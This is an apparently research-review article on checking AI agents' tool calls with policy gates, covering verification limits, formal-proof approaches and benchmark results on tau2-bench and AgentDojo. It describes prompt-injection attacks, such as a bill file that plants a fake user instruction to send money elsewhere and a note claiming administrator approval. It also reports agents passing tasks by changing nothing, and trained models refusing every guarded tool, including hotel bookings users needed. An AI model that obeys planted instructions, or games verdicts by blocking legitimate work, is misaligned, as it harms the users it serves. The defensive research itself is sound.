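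Sapien's conditions can be any Python function, and Sapien evaluates them only on actual calls. The model can therefore write precise conditions, but a solver cannot generally analyze them in advance.

### Actions that contain a program

Tracking running totals and sequences works because each tool does one known thing. But a tool such as `run_python` takes a whole program as its argument, and that program may do anything the machine allows. A flag such as "the text contains the word delete" gives little information about what the program will do. The Sapien researchers disabled Toolathlon's general Python tool for all agents in their tests.

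Pérez-Acle asks whether a gate could do better by reading the program, with unlimited time to think. His theorems rest on three assumptions:

- The agent can write programs in a language that can express any computation, with no fixed limit on time or memory.
- The rule is about what a program visibly does, and not about its text.
- Every verdict needs evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

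Take the rule that a program must never delete the production database. A gate can confirm a violation by running the program in isolation until it tries to delete the database. Confirming that a program is safe is harder. Let M be any computation, and consider the program

`run M; if M finishes, delete the database`

This program is safe exactly when M never finishes. A gate that could certify every safe program could therefore certify every computation that runs forever, and Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no method can do this. M could be as simple as a search for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The program is then safe if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which no one has proved or disproved.

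Pérez-Acle proves similar results for two other rules:

| Rule | Can a gate confirm every violation? | Can it confirm every safe program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | yes | no |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | no | no |
| Eventually answer every request | no | no |
| Any of these within a fixed number of steps | yes | yes |

For the rule about secrets, the gate has to compare two runs. If only one has published something, the other may have stopped, which reveals the secret, or may just be slower, and no finite wait settles which. More generally, evidence can confirm that a program meets a requirement only if a finite record of its visible actions is enough to show it. Such a record can show that a program published a signed statement before acting, but not that it will never delete anything.

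A longer rulebook doesn't help, because for any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program that it can't certify. The program searches for its own certificate and deletes the database if it finds one. A certificate would therefore make the program unsafe, so the rulebook can never certify it, and the program never deletes anything.

If a program has a time limit, the gate can check it by running it in isolation for the full time, as the last row of the table shows. No checker can always be much faster, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. Any checker that answers well before the limit is wrong about that program. Finite memory also makes the check possible. A program with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states, so if it has not broken the rule after that many steps, it is repeating itself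 and will never break it. For 100 bits that is about 10^30 steps, which is too many to run, as with the truth table for a hundred flags.

None of this stops a gate from approving a useful subset of programs. Let O be the programs that the gate must allow, P all the safe ones, and A those it actually allows. The gate needs only

`O ⊆ A ⊆ P`

where ⊆ means "is contained in". If every program the company needs has a simple, recognizable form, the gate can check for that form and refuse everything else. The Linux kernel does this with eBPF, a system for loading small extension programs: its verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. Another method, proof-carrying code, requires each program to arrive with a proof that the receiver can check.

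However, the gate also refuses some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested the crude rule "contains no forbidden operation anywhere" on all very small state machines. The rule admitted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. A better verifier would admit more safe machines than this rule does.

His work is a single-author preprint, but he acknowledges that the main impossibility result follows from standard theory. His simulations suggest that ordinary programs rarely cause problems. Among 2.2 million random programs, 1.6% were unsafe, and running them for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one. However, random programs are a poor guide to code that an attacker has influenced, because the attacker can delay the unsafe behavior until after the last step tested.

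For most agents, the practical approach is to gate what the program does instead of the program itself. The company runs the code in an isolated environment without passwords or direct network access, and each attempt to reach an outside system becomes an ordinary tool call, which is narrow enough for a gate to check. A program can still hide a secret in permitted output, because the gate checks only one run.

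### Whether a message is misleading

A customer-service agent drafts an email saying that a delayed order "has left our warehouse". The recipient is correct, the tool is allowed and the statement is true, but the order went to another warehouse and the customer will wait three more weeks. As with a paraphrased confidential plan, a person or a model has to read the email and judge whether it is misleading before the gate has a flag to check. Similarly, a gate can check that a change request includes a reason and a manager's signature, but a person or a model has to judge whether "no longer needed" is a good reason.

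Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and deception outside their proofs for this reason. In Sapien's tests on Toolathlon, 84% of the attacks that the policies failed to rule out depended on meaning. The attacker's content was usually in a file or message that the task legitimately required.

Several systems use a language model to judge requirements that flags cannot express. A Sapien policy can include a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether an email faithfully summarizes a document, and the model receives only those two texts. AgentCore policies can call a separate AWS service that checks free text for inappropriate content, according to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*.

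Ray measured how often such judgments miss attacks and block legitimate instructions. He had 23 models score 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attackers' goals, and set each model's threshold to keep missed attacks below a target. With a 5% target, the procedure blocked every instruction for every model. This mostly reflects the small sample, because the standard correction needs at least 19 attacks to certify a 5% miss rate, even if the model misses none, and only half of the 35 were used to set the threshold. With a 10% target, one of the better models missed about 1% of attacks but blocked 78% of legitimate instructions. Adding a short note that claimed an administrator's approval raised the miss rate by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 models.

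A company can avoid some of these judgments by restricting the agent to filling in approved email templates. The gate can then compare each blank with the company's records. The template for delayed orders could require the expected delivery date, which would have prevented the misleading email. However, the agent can't answer questions that no template covers, so a person has to handle those emails.

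### What follows from an action

Even an accurate description of an action may leave out its effects. The clean-up agent terminates a machine that is correctly labeled as a test machine, and the next morning the payroll run fails because it relied on a file stored there. The gate that checked the termination had no information about payroll.

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to verify effects directly. Their framework has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. For a gate, the statement to prove would change from "every allowed action satisfies the rule" to something like

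`for every situation w and every allowed action a: P(harm | w, a) ≤ ε`

where the world model supplies the probability of harm and ε is the largest risk the company accepts.

For the cloud account, the world model could be a map of which services depend on which machines. Suppose the specification requires every customer-facing service to keep running if any one machine fails, and the web shop runs on a main server with a standby. Terminating the standby would leave the shop with no server if the main one failed, so the verifier rejects the termination even if nobody has tagged the standby as a production machine.

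The strongest argument for this approach is that one rule about outcomes can replace many rules about actions. An agent can take the shop offline by terminating a server, detaching its disk or changing a network setting. A policy gate needs a rule for each route, including those nobody has thought of, but the specification covers every route that the model represents. The proof can also be checked no matter who wrote it, so an untrusted AI system could do much of the work of writing it.

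Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) objects that a proof about a model is not a strong guarantee about the physical world. He argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model well enough. For instance, proving that a machine for making DNA can never produce something dangerous would require predicting what molecules do in the human body. Even a good model needs detailed, hard-to-collect data about the current state of the world. He also doubts that advanced AI will remove these obstacles in time, because an AI capable of removing them might already be dangerous.

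The first objection does not refute the proposal, since Dalrymple and colleagues present their guarantees as relative to the world model and allow them to be probabilistic. The objection about complexity is harder to answer. A company can map the dependencies between its own machines, and a cautious model can treat any unknown connection as a dependency, but nobody has a comparable model of how customers will react to an email. The map of machines also needs accurate records, as the flags did.

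Later work has made more progress on reducing the labor of writing proofs than on world models. Moon and Varshney use language models to write proofs, to remove a bottleneck that Dalrymple and colleagues identified. But Moon and Varshney's theorem covers only the actions that the agent's software allows, not their effects, so it does not address Dickson's point about complexity.

Where no adequate model exists, a company can make the action reversible and wait. The agent could shut a machine down and keep its disk for a month instead of deleting it. If the payroll run fails, somebody restarts the machine. The company has to pay for the storage, and a job that runs once a year could still fail after the disk is deleted.

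## What gates achieve in tests

When a gate wrongly refuses an action, legitimate work goes undone. Researchers have mainly used two benchmarks, τ²-bench and AgentDojo, to measure what gates stop and how much legitimate work they prevent.

### The two benchmarks

In τ²-bench, an agent handles requests from a customer simulated by another language model. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. There are 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, and researchers run each one several times because the results vary.

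*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which reuses the airline tasks, keeps the original scoring. A run passes if the database ends in exactly the state the reference solution produces and the agent has told the customer every required fact. A language model also judges whether the agent followed the policy, but its verdict doesn't affect the score. An agent that makes the right booking without asking for the required confirmation can therefore pass. The airline tools don't enforce the policy either. According to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026), the policy document warns twice that the booking system doesn't check the cancellation rules.

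AgentDojo has four simulated settings, called suites: banking, Slack, travel and office work. Within each suite, it pairs every ordinary task with every attacker's goal, so the 16 banking tasks and nine goals make 144 pairs. In one pair, the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file. The file contains a message, supposedly from the user, that tells the agent to send money to another account first. Researchers also run the tasks without attacks to measure how much ordinary work the agent completes.

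Most of the agents in these tests used models well behind the best models of late 2026. Reddy and colleagues used gpt-4o-mini for their main results and gpt-5.2 for a smaller test. Yu and colleagues used gemma-4-26B and Llama-3.3-70B, and Yu trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 4 billion parameters. A stronger model would probably break fewer rules without a gate, so these results may overstate how much a gate would help a current agent. A stronger model might also recover better after a refusal.

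### Four hand-written gates

Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates for the airline policy. They block ineligible cancellations, baggage changes that break the allowance rules, changes to the number of passengers, and changes to records that the agent has not read. With gpt-4o-mini, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6% (74 of 250 runs) to 42.0% (105 of 250). A replication with new random seeds and three times as many runs gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

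Most of the improvement was in the 26 tasks where a gate refused something. Success there rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. In the other 24 tasks it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled this correctly in all 16 runs, while those without succeeded at most once in 16. The gate reads the facts from the database, so the customer's false claims don't affect its decision. In another task, the gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which never found a permitted plan and failed all five runs.

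With gpt-5.2, the success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result, and the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The gates blocked at least one call in 43 of the 250 runs. In three tasks where the gates blocked calls, the agent did worse than without them.

The replication used new seeds but the same 50 tasks, so it does not show that the gates would work on new tasks. The gain also depends heavily on the choice of tasks, and was 30 points instead of 12.4 on eight tasks selected because they often provoke violations. The gates return a reason with each refusal, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain may come from this explanation rather than from the block.

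Reddy and colleagues measured precision by comparing each refused call with the reference solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its refusals, while the baggage gate was right in only 5%. They credit the cancellation gate with nearly all of the improvement, but the evidence for this is mixed. When they removed it from a set of five gates, success fell by only 2 points, much less than the total gain. Removing any one of the other four raised success, so a team that looked only at the overall improvement would have kept gates that made the agent worse.

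Gates did not help where the tools already enforced the rules. On eight retail tasks, agents succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, where faulty calls usually return an error, a gate that checked calls against the tools' definitions blocked no calls in 200 tasks.

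### Compiled gates in customer service

Yu and colleagues tested the airline and retail rules that their compiler, NOMOS, had produced, and counted violations with their separate hand-written rules. The table shows the number of calls to tools that change the database, with gemma-4-26B as the agent. The last column is the difference between the two before it.

| Policy | Gate | Executed changes | Violations | Changes without a violation |
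|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | no | 353 | 234 (66.3%) | 119 |
| Airline | yes | 116 | 3 (2.6%) | 113 |
| Retail | no | 611 | 188 (30.8%) | 423 |
| Retail | yes | 582 | 40 (6.9%) | 542 |

The airline agent made only a third as many changes with the gate, which refused 226 attempts. The number of changes without a violation hardly fell, from 119 to 113, so almost all the missing changes were violations. In retail, the number of changes without a violation rose. Missing confirmations caused 84% of the retail refusals, and the number probably rose because the agent asked for confirmation after a refusal and then repeated the call.

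The reductions are smaller if one "yes" from the customer is counted as covering several announced changes. With that rule, the violation rate fell from 36.8% to 2.6% for the airline and from 13.6% to 5.3% in retail.

With a gate, success on the airline tasks rose from 39.2% to 47.6%. This gain is within the range of chance, but the gains in completing a task two, three or four times in a row are not. Retail success fell from 52.4% to 50.2%, also within the range of chance. However, 52 of the 239 successful retail runs without a gate broke a rule, compared with 11 of 229 with one. If only runs that broke no rules count as successes, retail success rose from 41.0% to 47.8%. That gain almost disappears if one "yes" may cover several changes.

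An agent can also pass many of the airline tasks by changing nothing, because the right outcome is to refuse the customer's request. With Llama-3.3-70B, the gate raised success from 22.8% to 46.8%, although the agent made only 28 changes in 250 runs. A success rate of 46.8% is 117 runs, so the agent changed nothing in at least 89 of the runs that passed. Yu later trained a model that made no changes on 20 of the airline tasks, and it still passed 31.7% of its runs, up from 21.7% before training. Stopping an agent from granting requests it should refuse is useful, but an agent that a gate blocks at every turn can get the same score as one that understood the policy.

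Some refusals were wrong. The rule compiled from "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" also blocks cabin upgrades that keep the same flights, although the policy allows them. Yu and colleagues found four clear cases of this error in a sample of refusals from successful runs. An earlier comparison with hand-written rules had missed the problem because those rules contained the same mistake and so agreed with all 228 airline refusals checked.

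### Planted instructions

AgentDojo has no written policies, so Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each suite and compiled it with NOMOS. In the banking suite, the attack success rate fell from 46.5% to zero, but the agent completed only 70.8% of ordinary tasks, down from 79.2%. The table compares the gate with other defenses on the same tasks, all using gemma-4-26B.

| Defense | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without attacks |
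|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Mark outside text as data | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeat the user's request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Remove tools that seem unnecessary | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

In 122 of the 288 attacked runs, the agent issued a call with the attacker's account number or password, and the gate refused every such call. The zero excludes the eight runs, mentioned earlier, in which the agent sent an injected payment to a known payee. The 8.3-point loss in ordinary work is uncertain, because with only 16 tasks the confidence interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1. Yu and colleagues revised the banking policy after seeing that its first version blocked ordinary tasks, so the loss on new tasks could be larger.

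Progent is the closest competitor in this test. It also checks tool calls with fixed rules, but a language model writes a new set for each user request. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks against it occurred in two bill-paying tasks where the user does not name the recipient's account, so rules based on the request could not specify the right recipient. The NOMOS rule comes from the bank's policy, which limits payments to people the user has named or has dealt with before. It blocked the attacker in both tasks, but in one of them it also blocked payment of the real bill.

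This comparison is not neutral, because the developers of NOMOS ran it and chose the model. They could test only the version of Progent with automatic rules. Progent's developers report that attacks succeeded in 1.0% of cases with automatic rules, with task success 3 points lower, and in none with hand-written rules. The difference between NOMOS and Progent in ordinary work could also be due to chance.

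The cost of the NOMOS gate varied greatly across the four suites:

| Suite | Successful attacks, no gate | With gate | Ordinary tasks completed, no gate | With gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% | 0.0% | 79.2% | 70.8% |
| Slack | 70.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% | 3.6% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% | 0.0% | 87.5% | 65.0% |

Four of the five successful travel attacks only made the agent recommend a hotel in its reply, so there was no tool call to refuse. In the fifth, the agent created a calendar event, which the compiled rule allowed because it checked only whether the user had asked for some change.

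On Slack, the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 19 of 21 to 3. More than half of that loss came from the repair described earlier, which blocks any target the user has not named. Yu and colleagues conclude that such a gate prevents too many ordinary tasks to be practical for open-ended messaging.

The benchmark's score can also overstate how many attacks succeed. With Llama-3.3-70B, AgentDojo recorded successful attacks in 11 of the 105 Slack runs with the gate. The attacker's goal was to add a new user to the workspace. The gate had refused every call, but AgentDojo scores that goal by the calls the agent issues, including those that never run.

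### Training an agent on the gate's verdicts

A gate does not change the model, which may keep proposing the same forbidden calls. Yu tested whether the verdicts could train the model to propose fewer. For a run of the agent, the reward is

`r = u − λv`

where `u` is 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, `v` is the number of calls the gate would refuse, and λ sets the penalty for each. Yu did not optimize this number directly but used its two parts to sort runs into good and bad examples. A good run completes the task with no forbidden call. A bad run of the same task contains one, and the example ends right after it. Training then makes the model more likely to act as in the good run than as in the bad one.

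The experiment used three AgentDojo suites and 113 such pairs. Other versions kept the good runs and the training method but chose the bad runs differently. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B under attack on tasks held out from training, with no gate running.

| Bad examples | Runs with a forbidden call | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.2% | 12.4% | 35.5% |
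| Failed runs without a forbidden call | 31.9% | 6.5% | 41.0% |
| Any failed runs | 20.2% | 1.2% | 45.1% |
| Runs in which the attack succeeded | 22.0% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| Runs with a forbidden call | 10.3% | 0.5% | 39.9% |

Training on the gate's verdicts reduced forbidden calls the most, but the same gate both chose the training examples and counted the violations. Attack success is a more independent measure because AgentDojo determines it without the gate. By that measure, training on the gate's verdicts was no better than training on runs in which the attack succeeded. The practical advantage of using the verdicts is that nobody has to label the attacks.

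The improvement partly carried over to new situations. Under an unfamiliar style of attack, the share of runs with a forbidden call fell from 37.7% to 11.0%. A model trained only on banking and travel made forbidden calls in 16.7% of its office-work runs, down from 34.8%. When the gate was running, it blocked at least one call in 8.8% of the trained model's runs, compared with 39.2% before training.

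A model can also earn good verdicts by avoiding every guarded tool, even when the user needs one. Yu checked for this and found it, most clearly in the airline model that stopped making changes altogether. Its training used verdicts from hand-written rules, and the bad examples were largely booking changes, which many tasks require.

Yu also tested the AgentDojo model in 41 situations where it could use a guarded tool in either a permitted or a forbidden way. After training, the share of situations in which it made a forbidden call fell from 56.1% to zero, and the share in which it made a permitted call rose from 19.5% to 24.4%. The model learned some of the distinction for payments and emails, but it made no call in the other 31 situations, which included every chance to reserve a hotel or create a calendar event. On the held-out travel tasks that required a change, its success rate under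 attack fell from 64.3% to zero.

A model might instead learn to make harmful calls that the gate wrongly allows, such as injected payments to known payees. The results show no sign of this on banking, where allowed payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 runs. However, the model trained on a fixed set of examples, so it had little chance to discover such gaps. A model that trained against a live gate for many rounds would have more chance to find them.

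The gate's mistakes also affect the reward. Of 71 successful training runs that the gate flagged for a violation, 26 were flagged only because the gate refused the change the user had asked for. One travel rule checks the user's request for words such as "schedule" and "update", so it refuses when the user asks the agent to "add an event". Yu recommends replaying the untrained model's runs through the gate before training to find such refusals, but left the rules unchanged in this experiment.

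### What verification contributed

No solver had verified the policies of the gates in these experiments. Reddy and colleagues wrote short programs by hand, and Yu and colleagues checked their rules only by comparing names in lists. The results therefore show what gates can do, but not how much a formal proof adds.

NOMOS's ablation comes closest to answering that question. Yu and colleagues had a model propose rules, kept the proposals fixed, and switched off the compiler's checks one by one. They then counted the rules that could never work, such as a rule that blocked the only tools that could satisfy it.

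| Compiler checks | Airline rules | Cannot work | Retail rules | Cannot work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| No check for rules that block their own remedy | 8 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| No check that tools have the needed arguments | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| No check that some tool can satisfy the rule | 9 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| All off | 14 | 8 | 5 | 3 |

Without any checks, more than half of the rules in each domain could not work. Three of the checks test for almost the same faults that define such a rule, so switching them off lets these rules through, as expected. The result is useful because it shows how often the model proposes them. Yu and colleagues did not run agents with the faulty airline and retail rules, so the test doesn't show how many violations or failed tasks those rules would have caused.

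The Slack repair does isolate the effect of one check in a test with a live agent, because the two sets of rules differed only in that repair. But finding a rule that refers to an argument its tool doesn't have doesn't require a solver.

AutoCedar does use a solver, but its tests measure policy writing rather than the behavior of agents. Vatsa and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 100 policy-writing tasks, each with a formal target, and varied the feedback:

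| What the model received | Policies that met the target |
|---|---|
| The requirements and schema, one attempt | 85 |
| The target as well, one attempt | 84 |
| The verifier's ordinary messages, repeated attempts | 94 |
| Messages saying whether to tighten or loosen the policy, repeated attempts | 100 |

The increase from 84 to 94 came with both the verifier's messages and extra attempts, so some of it might be due to the extra attempts alone. The increase from 94 to 100 is better evidence about the feedback, because both versions allowed repeated attempts.

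AutoCedar's test on 200 cases, described earlier, also shows that a policy can be proved to meet its target and still differ from what was intended. AutoCedar completed 197 cases, and it returns a policy only if the solver has proved that the policy meets its target. But 19 of those policies, about one in ten, differed from the independently prepared ones. Direct generation did worse, but the two methods also differed in how they broke down and reviewed the requirements, so the improvement cannot be attributed to the solver alone.

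In *Soteria*, a program verifier called Dafny checks an agent's plan against the policy before the agent acts, and a monitor then checks each call as the agent works. On 207 tasks with four models, every run followed the formal rules, compared with at most 93% for the other methods. The monitor alone would explain this, because it blocks any call that breaks those rules. Verifying the plan could therefore help only by raising task success, which was 4.7 to 43.9 points higher than with the best alternative. Some of that gain may come from giving the agent a detailed plan rather than from verifying it.

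Winston and colleagues also tested a solver with running agents on the predecessor of τ²-bench. They report that checking each call with Z3 reduced policy violations and left overall accuracy unchanged. The solver checks only individual calls, so this is evidence for enforcing a policy rather than for proving one in advance.

Sondera reports blocking all 99 unsafe writes, but this is even weaker evidence because the same rules also blocked nearly every ordinary run that contained a write.

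A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks twice, first with a draft policy and then with the errors found by a solver corrected. Even that test could miss the benefit, because a solver is most useful for errors that appear only under an unusual combination of facts, and 50 airline tasks may not include one. If an error affects one request in 10,000, a test with 250 requests has about a 2.5% chance of including at least one affected request.
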